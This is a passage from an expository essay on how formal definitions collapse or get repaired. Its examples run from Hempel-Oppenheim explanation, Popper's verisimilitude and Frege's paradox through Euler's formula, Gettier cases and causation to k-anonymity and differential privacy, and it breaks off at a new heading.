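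T′ and C together entail that Everest is snowcapped. If all metals conduct, then the Eiffel Tower conducts if it is metal, and C gives the result. If instead all mountains are snowcapped, then either Everest is a mountain and so is snowcapped, or it is not a mountain and C again gives the result.

For condition 4, let K contain three basic sentences: the Eiffel Tower is metal, it does not conduct electricity, and Mount Everest is a mountain. These make the "if" part of C false, so they entail C, but they don't entail that Everest has snow. They would refute the original law but not T′, which is still true if all mountains are snowcapped. So with the weakened law, the Everest example satisfies the condition that Hempel and Oppenheim added to exclude it.

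Salmon points out that this construction makes T′ explain the snow, and not the original law. Whether this matters depends on how the two are related, which Kaplan made explicit by stating three requirements for any definition of explanation:

- R1: if a theory explains a sentence, so does any theory that entails the first theory.
- R2: if a theory explains some singular sentences, it also explains any singular sentence that follows from them.
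- R3: in at least one language, some theory explains one true sentence but not another, where neither sentence is a truth of logic.

R3 requires that the definition not be trivial. Kaplan showed that the 1948 definition meets R3, because a theory of the form "nothing is F" can explain why a particular thing is not F without explaining why it is G. But in a language with infinitely many names, the definition cannot meet R3 together with either R1 or R2. The definition becomes trivial if we also assume that a stronger theory explains at least as much as a weaker one, which most people would accept.

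Kaplan was less sure of R2. If a wire is metal, the law that metals conduct explains why it conducts. "The wire is metal or it conducts" follows from the fact that it conducts, so by R2 the law explains that sentence too. But the natural explanation uses the premise that the wire is metal, which entails the sentence without any law. Kaplan wrote that his intuition about such a case was unclear. He kept R2 because it seemed plausible in general and was the most natural protection against one of the five theorems.

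His repair has two stages. T directly explains E if T is a theory and there is a C such that

1. C is a conjunction of true basic sentences,
2. E is a disjunction of basic sentences,
3. T and C together entail E, and
4. C alone does not entail E.

T also explains any singular sentence that follows from those it explains directly. This version rules out the explanation of seawater, because C can no longer be an "or" sentence. "Seawater is not a metal" is true and basic, but it doesn't entail the result when combined with the law, and "seawater conducts electricity" entails the result without the law. Kaplan proved that his version meets all three of his requirements.

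In 1963 the philosopher Jaegwon Kim proposed another repair, which added a condition to the original definition. As Salmon reports it, the condition is that when C is rewritten as a series of "or" sentences joined by "and", E must not entail any sentence in the series. The seawater premise is a single "or" sentence, and "seawater conducts electricity" entails it by addition, so Kim's condition rules it out. The condition also rules out the premise about the Eiffel Tower and Mount Everest.

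Seven years later, Charles G. Morgan (1970), in *Kim on Deductive Explanation*, showed that the definition with Kim's conditions is open to a trivialization very similar to the 1961 ones. Cambridge University Press' *Crossref Citations* also lists a 1973 article by Morgan on Omer's account of explanation and a 1976 article on Tuomela's.

Salmon thought that Eberle, Kaplan and Montague had found a genuine defect, but a technical one that tinkering could repair. In *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, he groups their critique with sympathetic efforts to remove flaws and separates it from the objections of philosophers who rejected the whole approach. That describes the critics' attitude well. But Salmon credited two repairs with solving the problem, one of them Kim's, and Morgan's proof gives some reason to suspect that the conditions were missing something more basic.

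### Popper's comparison of false theories

Karl Popper's definition of closeness to the truth, which he published in 1963, collapsed more completely. Popper compared what theories entail. Let A_T be the set of true statements that theory A entails, and A_F the set of false ones. Then A is closer to the truth than B if

$$B_T\subseteq A_T\quad\text{and}\quad A_F\subseteq B_F$$

and at least one of the two pairs of sets is not equal. In other words, A entails every truth that B does and no falsehood that B doesn't, and A is better than B in at least one of these respects. This is an attractive idea, and it needs no list of basic properties or count of errors.

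In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, under this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than any other theory. To see why, suppose that A is false and closer to the truth than B. Since A is false, it entails some false statement f, and by the definition B entails f too. A must be better than B in one of two ways:

- A entails a truth t that B does not. Then A also entails "t and f", which is false because f is. By the definition, B must entail every falsehood that A does, so B entails "t and f", and therefore t. This contradicts the assumption that B does not entail t.
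- B entails a falsehood g that A does not. Then B also entails "if f then g", which is true because f is false. By the definition, A must entail every truth that B does, so A entails "if f then g". A also entails f, so it entails g, which again is a contradiction.

The weather example shows what goes wrong. If the weather is hot, rainy and windy, "cold, rainy and windy" should be closer to the truth than "cold, dry and still". The first theory entails the truth "it is rainy", but also the falsehood "it is cold and rainy", and the second theory entails neither. Adding a truth to a false theory always adds a falsehood as well.

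Popper's definition can still rank some true theories. For example, if it is hot and rainy, saying so is closer to the truth than saying only that it is hot. But Popper wanted to explain how science can progress from one false theory to a better one, and under his definition no false theory is closer to the truth than another.

### Inconsistent systems that left something behind

A contradiction is the most extreme form of triviality, because in standard logic it proves everything. If p is provable, then so is "p or q" for any q. If not-p is also provable, q follows. Yet two of the most useful formal systems in mathematics were developed from inconsistent ones.

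In 1893 Gottlob Frege published the first volume of a system for deriving arithmetic from logic. One of its axioms, Basic Law V, implies that for any condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege in 1902 about the set R of all sets that are not members of themselves. Such a set would satisfy

$$R\in R\iff R\notin R$$

Frege added a hasty repair to his second volume in 1903, but this failed too. The logician Stanisław Leśniewski showed in 1938 that the repaired system allows at most one object to exist, which is not enough for arithmetic.

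By then, mathematicians had a better solution. In 1908 Ernst Zermelo replaced the assumption that every condition determines a set with a weaker one. A condition φ only picks out members of a set A that people already have:

$$\{x\in A:\varphi(x)\}$$

Russell's argument showed that Frege's system was inconsistent, but in Zermelo's system it proves an ordinary theorem, that no set contains everything. For any set A, let R_A be the set of members of A that are not members of themselves. If R_A were in A, it would be a member of itself exactly when it wasn't. So R_A is not in A, which means A does not contain everything. Zermelo's system, with some additions, later became the standard foundation of mathematics.

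Part of Frege's work also survived. He had needed Basic Law V mainly to prove that there are as many Fs as Gs exactly when the Fs and Gs can be paired off one-to-one. In the 1980s, philosophers and logicians showed that this principle is enough to derive arithmetic without Basic Law V, and that it is consistent if a standard axiom system for arithmetic is.

Church's first system of logic, which he published in 1932, lasted only about two years before his students Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser found a contradiction in it. The logician Haskell Curry later found a shorter argument against systems of this kind. Take any statement q and let

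$$N=\lambda x.\,(x(x)\to q),\qquad X=N(N)$$

Here X reduces to "if X then q". Suppose X is true. Then "if X then q" is also true, and q follows. This proves "if X then q". X reduces to that statement, so X is true, and therefore q is too. Since q could be anything, the system proves everything.

Church kept the λ-notation and dropped the logical symbols, including "if", which left the λ-calculus. Formulas in the λ-calculus can still apply to themselves. For example, (λx.x(x))(λx.x(x)) reduces to itself forever, but a calculation that never ends doesn't prove a false statement.

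In 1936 Church and Rosser also proved that the λ-calculus itself is not trivial. If a formula reduces to two different results, both can always be reduced further to the same formula. The formulas for 1 and 2 cannot be reduced further, so no calculation can show them to be equal.

### When a repair lasts

The failure of Frege's own repair shows that a failed first repair is not enough reason to give up on an idea. It is more informative to ask whether critics can name the assumption that caused the collapse, and whether people can still do the work they care about without it. Frege's opponents could point to Basic Law V, and mathematicians who gave it up kept arithmetic and most of their other uses for sets. Church gave up his logic but could still study calculable functions, because that work needed only the λ-notation.

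The definitions of explanation and verifiability contained no such assumption. Salmon traced the trouble to addition (inferring "A or B" from A) and related moves, which relevance logics exclude because they introduce irrelevant material. Scientists can't easily do without "or", so the repairs of the 1948 definition restricted the form of the premises. But a premise of any grammatical form can be irrelevant to a fact. The definitions lacked an account of when a premise is relevant to the conclusion, and entailment alone does not supply one. So it is unsurprising that a new compound defeated Kim's conditions much as the old ones had defeated Hempel and Oppenheim's. Ayer's criterion had a similar history, and the philosopher Crispin Wright was still repairing it in 1989.

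A repair is also more convincing if the original argument still has a place in the new system and people can see exactly why it no longer leads to a contradiction. Russell's argument became a theorem about sets, and Curry's formula became a calculation that doesn't end. A condition that merely forbids the offending compound gives no comparable reason to think that other compounds won't produce a contradiction.

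The strongest reassurance is a proof that the repaired definition can't collapse in the same way. Church and Rosser had one for the λ-calculus. Kaplan proved that his version of explanation satisfies R3, but that guarantees only that in some language one theory fails to explain one fact. It doesn't rule out absurd explanations elsewhere. Some successful systems lack such a proof. Nobody has proved Zermelo's set theory consistent without assuming something at least as strong, so people rely partly on the fact that no contradiction has been found since 1908.

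### How late the proofs came

A trivialization result is hard to argue with, but it often arrives late:

| Definition or system | Published | Collapse | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church's first logic | 1932 | 1934 | 2 |
| Ayer's first definition | 1936 | 1939 | 3 |
| Ayer's second definition | 1946 | 1949 | 3 |
| Kim's version of explanation | 1963 | 1970 | 7 |
| Frege's system | 1893 | 1902 | 9 |
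| Popper's closeness to the truth | 1963 | 1974 | 11 |
| Hempel and Oppenheim's explanation | 1948 | 1961 | 13 |

The longest delays weren't due to the difficulty of the proofs. The argument against Popper's definition takes a few lines, and any logician could have found it in 1963. Salmon knew of only one major critical article on Hempel and Oppenheim's paper in its first decade, so few people can have been looking for flaws in the formal definition. Hempel and Oppenheim had found the first Mount Everest example before they published.

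Five years without a collapse is therefore weak evidence that a new definition is safe. Four of the seven collapses in the table came later than that. The table also includes only definitions that collapsed, so it doesn't show how likely collapse is for a definition that nobody has attacked yet. It is more useful to find out who has tried to trivialize the definition and what they tried.

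## Reading the counterexamples

A trivialization result undermines a definition for every case at once. More often, critics find a single case where the definition seems to give the wrong answer. Counting these counterexamples is less useful than asking how accepting one would affect the definition and whether a general recipe produces more of them. The count depends partly on how hard people have looked, and one case can stand for infinitely many others.

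### Euler's formula and its exceptions

In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed a pattern in polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. If V is the number of corners (vertices), E the number of edges and F the number of faces, then

$$V-E+F=2$$

For a cube, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and for a square-based pyramid it is 5 − 8 + 5 = 2. But early in the nineteenth century mathematicians found polyhedra for which the result isn't 2. One is a cube with a smaller cubical hollow inside it. Another is a picture frame made of four bars, with a sloping front and back so that neighbouring bars meet in real edges at the corners.

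| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cubical hollow | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Picture frame | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |

Lakatos made this formula the main example of his book *Proofs and Refutations* (1976). He described several ways in which mathematicians can respond to such exceptions, including these:

- Monster-barring. Defenders say that the hollow cube was never a real polyhedron, and reword the definition to exclude it, for instance by requiring the surface to be in one piece. The picture frame then needs another clause.
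- Exception-barring. Defenders admit that the hollow cube is a polyhedron, but claim the formula only for a class that seems safe, such as convex polyhedra, which have no dents, hollows or holes.
- Lemma-incorporation. Defenders look for the step in the proof that fails for the exceptions, and make it a condition of the theorem.

Werndl agrees with Lakatos that monster-barring and exception-barring are inferior because they ignore the proof. Without looking at the proof, nobody knows whether Euler's formula holds for all the solids that remain. Restricting the formula to convex polyhedra is also too cautious, because some non-convex solids satisfy it. An L-shaped block, for example, has 12 vertices, 18 edges and 8 faces, and 12 − 18 + 8 = 2.

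The proof in question was Augustin-Louis Cauchy's, from about the time when the exceptions appeared:

1. Imagine that the surface is made of rubber. Remove one face and stretch the rest out flat. F has gone down by 1, so it is enough to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
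3. Remove the triangles one at a time from the outside, in a suitable order. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or one vertex, two edges and one face. Neither changes the total.
4. The last triangle has 3 vertices, 3 edges and 1 face, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

The proof fails at step 1 for both exceptions. If we remove a face from the picture frame, the rest still forms a closed loop that we can't stretch flat. If we remove an outer face from the hollow cube, the inner surface stays closed. Lemma-incorporation therefore limits the theorem to polyhedra that we can stretch flat after removing one face. The restricted theorem includes the L-shaped block and excludes the two exceptions because the proof doesn't work for them.

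The exceptions also led to a better formula. In 1813 the mathematician Simon Lhuilier found that for a solid with h holes through it,

$$V-E+F=2-2h$$

The faces must not have holes. The picture frame has one hole, so the result is 0. A window frame with a bar down the middle has two, so the result is −2. If a solid has several separate surfaces, we add their totals, so the hollow cube gets 2 + 2 = 4.

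Euler's original formula has infinitely many counterexamples, since a frame can have any number of holes. Lhuilier's formula covers all these frames, whereas listing those with three, four and five holes as exceptions would have made Euler's formula look worse and worse. Mathematicians had found that V − E + F measures something about a solid's shape, and this quantity later became a basic tool of topology.

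### The functions that horrified Hermite

People think of a continuous curve as one that they can draw without lifting the pen. The standard definition, which nineteenth-century mathematicians developed, is that a function f is continuous at a point a if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that

$$|x-a|<\delta\;\Rightarrow\;|f(x)-f(a)|<\varepsilon$$

In other words, we can keep f(x) as close to f(a) as we like by keeping x close enough to a.

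In 1872 Karl Weierstrass presented a function that satisfies this definition everywhere but has no slope at any point. One version of it is

$$W(x)=\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\left(\tfrac12\right)^n\cos(13^n\pi x)$$

Each term is a wave, and the first ten terms give W(x) to within about 0.002 for every x. Adding more terms makes the approximation as good as we like, so the sums converge uniformly, which guarantees that W is continuous. But each wave is half as high as the one before and one-thirteenth as wide, so it is 6.5 times as steep. The steepness grows without limit, and Weierstrass proved that the other waves can't cancel it out, so the curve stays jagged however far we zoom in.

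Most mathematicians had expected a continuous curve to have a slope except at isolated points, and André-Marie Ampère had published a supposed proof of this in 1806. Charles Hermite wrote in 1893 that he turned away in fright and horror from functions without derivatives. Henri Poincaré complained that people used to invent functions for a practical purpose, and now invented them to show that their predecessors had reasoned badly.

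Anyone who treated these reactions as considered judgements about continuity would have counted W as a counterexample to the definition. The obvious fix, requiring a slope at most points, would have contradicted the theorem that uniform limits of continuous functions are continuous. The finite sums of the waves are all smooth, so they would still count as continuous, but they converge uniformly to W, which would not.

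W also has the other properties that people wanted from continuity. For example, if it is negative at one point and positive at another, it is zero somewhere in between. So mathematicians kept the definition and stopped expecting continuous functions to have a slope. They already had a word, "differentiable", for functions that do.

Later results supported this choice. In 1931 Stefan Banach and Stefan Mazurkiewicz proved that, in a precise sense, most continuous functions have no slope anywhere. The standard mathematical model of Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, also uses continuous paths that, with probability 1, have no slope at any moment. A warning based on the number of "monsters", or on the eminence of the people who disliked them, would have been wrong.

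### A recipe against definitions of knowledge

The history of the word "knows" went differently. Many philosophers accepted that a person knows something if and only if

1. it is true,
2. the person believes it, and
3. the person is justified in believing it.

In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples in a paper of about three pages. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the person who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief was true and justified, but it seems wrong to say he knew it.

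The other case uses the rule of addition. Smith has excellent evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. He has no idea where Brown is. Jones turns out not to own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, almost all epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, agreed that Gettier had refuted the traditional definition. Many tried to repair it by changing the third condition or adding a fourth. Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, discussed several of these repairs:

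- Reliabilism counts a belief as justified if a reliable process produced it. But suppose that a driver with good eyesight passes through a region where, unknown to her, the residents have put up three fake barns for every real one. She looks at a real barn and thinks "That's a fine barn." Her eyesight is normally reliable and her belief is true, but she could easily have been looking at a fake.
- Alvin Plantinga required a person's faculties to be working properly in a suitable environment. Mary sees a man in her husband's usual chair, in somewhat dim light, and believes that her husband is in the living room. Her eyes are working as well as they do on the many evenings when she is right. This time the man is her husband's brother, but her husband is sitting elsewhere in the room, where she can't see him.
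- Defeasibility conditions require that no further evidence would undermine the belief. Very strong versions block these cases, but Zagzebski found a way around the weaker ones.

Some of these cases are more convincing than others. *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* points out that intuitions about the barns divide. But Zagzebski's main point doesn't depend on any single case, because she gave a recipe for producing new counterexamples to definitions of knowledge as true belief plus some condition X.

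1. If X doesn't guarantee truth, a belief can satisfy X and still be false because of bad luck. Start with a belief of this kind.
2. Add some good luck that makes the belief true but has nothing to do with X.

The result is a true belief that satisfies X, but only by chance, so it doesn't seem to be knowledge.

She applied the recipe to defeasibility with a story about a doctor. Dr Jones's patient has all the symptoms of virus X and very high levels of antibodies against it, and no other known virus fits the symptoms. Jones concludes that he has virus X. By bad luck, she is wrong, because an unknown virus is causing the symptoms and the antibodies remain from an old infection. Now suppose the patient has also just caught virus X, too recently for it to affect his symptoms or antibodies. Jones's belief is now true, but none of her evidence comes from the infection that makes it true.

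A strong enough defeasibility condition would exclude this case. If a belief is false, there is always some further fact that would undermine it, so a condition that allows no such facts guarantees truth. Nobody could then have this kind of justification for a false belief, so the recipe, which starts from a justified false belief, would no longer work. Few philosophers have accepted that justification guarantees truth.

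Zagzebski described two other responses. Philosophers could let justification and truth be almost independent, and accept that lucky true beliefs are sometimes knowledge. Or they could add a condition about luck, such as requiring that the person reached the truth because of good reasoning. No false belief meets this condition, so the recipe doesn't apply, but philosophers then have to explain what "because" means in a way that excludes the Dr Jones case.

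A recipe for generating counterexamples is more informative than a long list of them. A philosopher who knows the recipe for counterexamples to definitions of knowledge can predict that a new clause will fail if it leaves any gap between justification and truth, instead of treating each counterexample as a slip and hoping that the next clause will be the last. The diagonal argument was a similar recipe against primitive recursion and its extensions. Kleene tried to use it against Church's definition of computability and failed, which was a better reason to trust the definition than another dozen functions that fit it.

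It also helps to notice whether the counterexamples show that a definition is too broad or too narrow. Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, observed that since Gettier, virtually all the counterexamples to definitions of knowledge have been cases that satisfy the definition but don't seem to be knowledge. Ludwig Wittgenstein's counterexamples to definitions of "game", by contrast, were all games that the definitions left out. We should expect this if games merely resemble one another in various ways, because it is then easy to find a game that lacks any given feature. The opposite pattern for knowledge suggests that knowledge isn't a loose family of this kind.

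### When a definition can overrule a verdict

Justified true belief counts as a failed definition of knowledge under this report's rule, because epistemologists abandoned it. But no replacement has become standard, and Weatherson used the definition to argue that philosophers give up too easily when a definition conflicts with intuition.

Many intuitions are wrong. People often judge that two claims are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone, which is impossible. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought that an ordinary action such as scratching one's head is neither voluntary nor involuntary. Paul Grice later explained that calling such an action voluntary is true but sounds odd, because people rarely mention whether an action was voluntary unless something about it is suspect. His explanation let philosophers keep a simple account of "voluntary" and discount Ryle's intuition.

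Weatherson proposed four tests for a philosophical definition:

- It should agree with most intuitions about cases, especially strong ones. A counterexample does less damage if someone can explain why the intuition is mistaken.
- It should not have too many unacceptable theoretical consequences.
- The concept should be theoretically important, and so should the terms that define it.
- The definition should be simple.

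The definition of knowledge as justified true belief agrees poorly with intuitions, but Weatherson thought it might do better than its rivals on the other three criteria. He considered it "possible (although perhaps not likely)" that we should keep the definition and reject the intuition about Gettier's cases.

The comparison with continuity makes his reply look weaker for knowledge than for definitions in general. Mathematicians who kept the definition of continuity could name a theorem they would lose without it. Defenders of justified true belief can point to its simplicity, but not to comparable results that depend on it. They also need to explain why Gettier's cases mislead people, as Grice did for Ryle's.

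A single verdict can still be too weak to refute a theory. Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, described a method as "error-fragile" if one mistake can have catastrophic results. If philosophers permanently reject any theory that conflicts with an accepted verdict, one wrong verdict can make them reject a correct theory. The danger grows with the number of verdicts. If 50 verdicts each have a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is about 8%.

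A definition that fits every verdict will therefore probably fit some mistakes too. Williamson compared this to overfitting, which is when scientists draw a curve through every measurement, including the bad ones. Suppose that the true law is y = x, and that someone measures y at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The first three results are correct, but the last one is 4 instead of 3. The curve

$$y=x+\tfrac16x(x-1)(x-2)$$

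passes through all four points exactly. At x = 10 it gives 130, whereas the straight line that misses one measurement gives the correct answer, 10.

Asking more people doesn't fully solve the problem. A 2001 study reported that not everyone shares the usual intuition about Gettier's cases. Williamson wrote that later experiments have mostly found that philosophers and other people agree about thought experiments. But people can agree because they all rely on the same mental shortcut, and taking more care may just mean applying it more carefully.

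Williamson noted that this worry mostly disappears in mathematics, because people can prove that something is a counterexample. Nobody needs intuition to see that the picture frame gives 0. But a proof settles only what a definition implies. Even with Weierstrass's function, people still had to decide whether they wanted a continuous function to have a slope.

### Two descriptions of one evening

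Sometimes no definition can agree with all the verdicts. Clarke argued in *Why Your Causal Intuitions are Corrupt* that this is true of "what caused what". He used stories about invented drugs, which we can simplify as follows.

Joanna takes an amber pill and a black pill, and falls asleep at midnight. The amber pill contains a sedative and a stimulant. The black pill would make her body produce another sedative, but the stimulant prevents this. Without any sedative she would stay awake. Here are two ways to describe what happened:

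- The amber pill sedated Joanna. If she hadn't taken it, the black pill would have sedated her instead.
- The amber pill contained a stimulant that threatened to keep Joanna awake, but also an antidote that stopped it from doing so. If she hadn't taken the pill, she would have fallen asleep anyway.

Clarke told the stories separately, about people with different names, and informally surveyed philosophers and others. People typically said that the amber pill caused the sleep in the story that fits the first description, but denied it in the story that fits the second, where the pill was a mint. But both descriptions are true of Joanna's evening. The "antidote" is the amber pill's own sedative, and the stimulant threatened to keep her awake only by blocking the black pill.

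A definition that matches people's judgments about both stories must therefore give a different verdict on at least one of them when someone fills in the details. Clarke's argument assumes that a coherent theory of causation shouldn't change its verdicts in this way, and Halpern tried to prevent the same kind of instability. A defender could say that the short versions of the stories leave out too much for any verdict, but then the definition contradicts the judgments of everyone who gave one.

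If Clarke is right, every coherent definition of causation has a counterexample, so finding a counterexample to one definition is no reason to prefer another. His survey was informal, and he acknowledged that a theory published in 2021 seems to match intuitions in many of the main cases of both kinds. Still, a critic who expects a definition to match every intuition may be asking for the impossible.

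### A few test cases out of 50,745

Even where a perfect record is possible, people can check only a small part of it. In 2010 the philosopher Clark Glymour and several colleagues objected that philosophers judge definitions of causation by their intuitions about a tiny fraction of the possible cases. The cases multiply quickly. Suppose there are three possible causes and one effect, each of which either happens or doesn't. A causal model has arrows, without loops, showing which things directly influence which, and a rule for each thing that has arrows pointing to it.

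If one arrow points to the effect, there are 4 possible rules. The effect can happen when the cause does, happen when the cause doesn't, always happen, or never happen. Two arrows allow 16 rules and three allow 256. There are three ways to choose one cause and three ways to choose two, so the number of possibilities for the effect is

$$1+3\cdot4+3\cdot16+256=317$$

The causes can also influence one another. There is 1 way to have no arrows among them, 6 ways to have one arrow, 12 to have two and 6 to have three. Including the rules, this gives

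$$1+6\cdot4+12\cdot16+6\cdot64=601$$

There are 601 × 317 = 190,517 models. Some include rules that ignore a cause, such as the rule that the effect always happens. If every arrow must be able to make a difference, 199 × 255 = 50,745 models remain.

There are fewer distinct models than this total, because many differ only in their labels. There are 6 ways to rename the three causes and 16 ways to swap "happens" and "doesn't happen" for the four things. Each model therefore has at most 96 versions, counting itself, so there are at least 529 distinct models. That is still a lot of stories to ask people about. With a fourth cause, there would be 65,536 possible rules for the effect alone.

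This makes the absence of known counterexamples weak evidence that a definition is correct. If a definition gives the wrong verdict in 1% of the 50,745 models, or about 500, critics who test 20 models at random have an 82% chance of missing every failure. Philosophers instead choose cases that seem puzzling and are easy to tell as a story, so a definition can pass them all because its author had them in mind.

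A few counterexamples are just as hard to interpret. A definition that fails two of 20 test cases might fail in only those two models, or in half of the 50,745. Hitchcock (2021) notes that many authors have tried to refine Halpern and Pearl's definition, but the number of attempts doesn't show whether it fails in few models or many. It would help to find the feature of a model that makes the definition fail, and then look for other models that share it. Cauchy's proof helped with polyhedra in this way, by identifying a single step that fails for both the hollow cube and the picture frame.

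A computer could apply an exact definition to all 50,745 models, but someone would still have to judge which verdicts are right. *Introduction to Special Issue on 'Actual Causation'* (Baumgartner and Glynn 2013) summarizes Glymour's argument that people can't survey the huge number of possible structures by intuition, and that many interesting features appear only in structures more complicated than the usual test cases. People may have no clear intuition about a model with seven interacting causes. If so, the model provides no counterexample to the definition, but nothing supports the definition's verdict there either.

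Glymour and his colleagues therefore proposed a different method, which Baumgartner and Glynn call Euclidean. Researchers would state general principles about causes, much as Euclid stated axioms, and judge them by whether they help people to generalize, draw inferences and control what happens. Small departures from ordinary usage would be acceptable. David Danks, one of the colleagues, later suggested studying what people use the concept of cause for and how their minds produce causal judgements. Either kind of work could give people a reason to trust or reject a verdict about a model when nobody has an intuition about it.

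## Telling a principled repair from an ad hoc patch

When defenders of a definition accept a counterexample, they usually patch the definition. Some patches correct a real mistake, while ad hoc ones only remove the counterexample. People have found it surprisingly hard to say how the two differ.

### Poisoned bread

In *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions*, the philosopher Jeroen Smid considers the theory that all bread nourishes people. In August 1951, at least five people in the French village of Pont-Saint-Esprit died after eating bread. One defender of the theory could exempt the bread eaten there that month. Another could say that bread nourishes people unless it contains poison, and that this bread contained ergot, a poisonous fungus.

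Smid thinks the village repair is ad hoc because it doesn't explain why the bread killed anyone. The exception itself can't be the fault, since both repairs exclude the deadly loaves, as any correct theory must. On his definition, a solution is ad hoc if it is reasonable to expect an explanation and the solution lacks either a diagnosis of how the problem arose or an explanation of why the solution works.

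A solution can include a diagnosis and still be ad hoc. Tarski's pattern (T) leads to a contradiction when applied to "this sentence is not true". A philosopher could exempt only the sentences that cause contradictions, but that wouldn't explain why they cause them. Exempting all sentences that refer to themselves would be based on a diagnosis, that self-reference is the cause. But "This sentence contains five words" refers to itself and is harmless, so the philosopher would still have to explain when self-reference leads to a contradiction.

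Other accounts of "ad hoc" focus on evidence or generality, and Smid gives counterexamples to both. At first, astronomers' only evidence for Neptune was the odd motion of Uranus, yet there is no sign that they considered the new planet ad hoc. The rule "every condition determines a set, except where that leads to a contradiction" covers all the paradoxes of set theory, but it is blatantly ad hoc.

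Zermelo's set theory is a harder case. Several philosophers have called its restrictions ad hoc because Zermelo's only reason for them was to avoid the paradoxes. The philosopher George Boolos later popularized an explanation in which sets form in stages, each using only sets from earlier stages, so no stage can produce a set of all sets. Boolos admitted that one of the standard axioms, replacement, doesn't follow from this picture. The philosopher Penelope Maddy argues that axioms don't need such an explanation as long as they are simple, powerful and apparently consistent. By 1971, when Boolos wrote, mathematicians had relied on the theory for decades, so anyone who had rejected it as ad hoc would have raised a false alarm.

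These accounts suggest three questions to ask about a new clause:

- Can its author explain why the old version failed?
- Does it give the right verdict in cases that it was not made for?
- Does it make the definition simpler?

Only the question about explanation comes from Smid's definition. The others are worth asking because a clause fitted to a few known cases, like a curve drawn through every measurement, will probably do badly on others.

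### Hiding patients in a table

Hospitals often want to publish data for research without revealing anyone's diagnosis, but patients can sometimes be identified even when their names are left out. In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the governor of Massachusetts in such data by matching his date of birth, sex and postcode to a list of voters.

In 1998 Latanya Sweeney and Pierangela Samarati proposed k-anonymity as a definition of safe data. A table is k-anonymous if every record has the same identifying details as at least k − 1 others. Publishers can achieve this by making the details vaguer, for instance by giving an age as 30–39.

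Suppose four records in a 4-anonymous table all have the age range 30–39 and a postcode starting with 476, and all four patients have hepatitis. A neighbour who knows that Alice is 34, lives in that area and is in the table can't tell which record is hers, but can still infer that she has hepatitis.

In 2006 Ashwin Machanavajjhala and three colleagues responded with l-diversity, which in its simplest version requires each group to contain at least l different diagnoses. The requirement is based on a reasonable explanation of the problem, which is that hiding a person's record among others does not hide what those records have in common.

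But a group can be diverse and still reveal a lot. If 1% of the people in a table have a virus, and two of the four in Alice's group do, a reader's estimate of the chance that she has it rises from 1% to 50%. In 2007 Ninghui Li and two colleagues proposed t-closeness, which requires the mix of diagnoses in each group to be within a distance t of the mix in the whole table. This requirement also rules out the hepatitis group, unless nearly everyone in the table has hepatitis or t is very large. But a strict limit can hide what researchers want to know. If the virus is much more common among people over 80, the publisher can't show them as a separate group.

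Both repairs kept the assumption that people can judge privacy by inspecting one finished table. Suppose two hospitals treated Alice for the same illness. In one hospital's table, her group has flu, hepatitis, asthma and diabetes. In the other's, it has hepatitis, migraine, anaemia and gout. Each group has four different diagnoses, but only hepatitis appears in both, so someone who can find her group in each table can infer that she has it. A small t makes such an example harder to construct, but t-closeness sets no limit on what several tables reveal together.

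Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith started from a different idea in 2006. They made privacy a property of the procedure that produces the published data. A randomized procedure M is ε-differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

for every set S of possible results and every two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record. In other words, one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is small, the published result would have been almost as likely without Alice's record.

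A survey method from the 1960s satisfies this definition. Each person secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. The probability of saying yes is then 3/4 for a person whose true answer is yes and 1/4 for a person whose true answer is no. The ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. If a reader thinks Alice has a 1% chance of having the virus and then sees her answer "yes", the estimate rises only to about 2.9%. Researchers can still estimate the share p of people who have the virus, because about 1/4 + p/2 of respondents will say yes. If 30% say yes, that suggests p is about 10%.

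Differential privacy also handles repeated releases. If M₁ and M₂ use separate random choices, then for any results a and b,

$$\begin{aligned}\Pr[M_1(D)=a]\,\Pr[M_2(D)=b]&\le e^{\varepsilon_1}\Pr[M_1(D')=a]\;e^{\varepsilon_2}\Pr[M_2(D')=b]\\&=e^{\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2}\,\Pr[M_1(D')=a]\,\Pr[M_2(D')=b]\end{aligned}$$

The two releases together are (ε₁ + ε₂)-differentially private, even if someone chooses the second question after seeing the first answer. Enough releases will still leave hardly any protection. If Alice answers the same question ten times with fresh coins, the factor is 3¹⁰ = 59,049. But the publisher can calculate this in advance and stop earlier.

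The definition also explains why the earlier ones failed. How much a table reveals depends on what its readers already know, which nobody can tell from the table alone. The limit on the ratio holds regardless of what readers know.

Researchers adopted differential privacy as their standard definition, and the US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census, although many organizations still use k-anonymity. The new definition also somewhat changed what counts as a privacy breach. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer learns something about every smoker. Under differential privacy, this isn't a breach, because the study would have reached nearly the same result without any one smoker's data.

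### Sequences that a gambler can't beat

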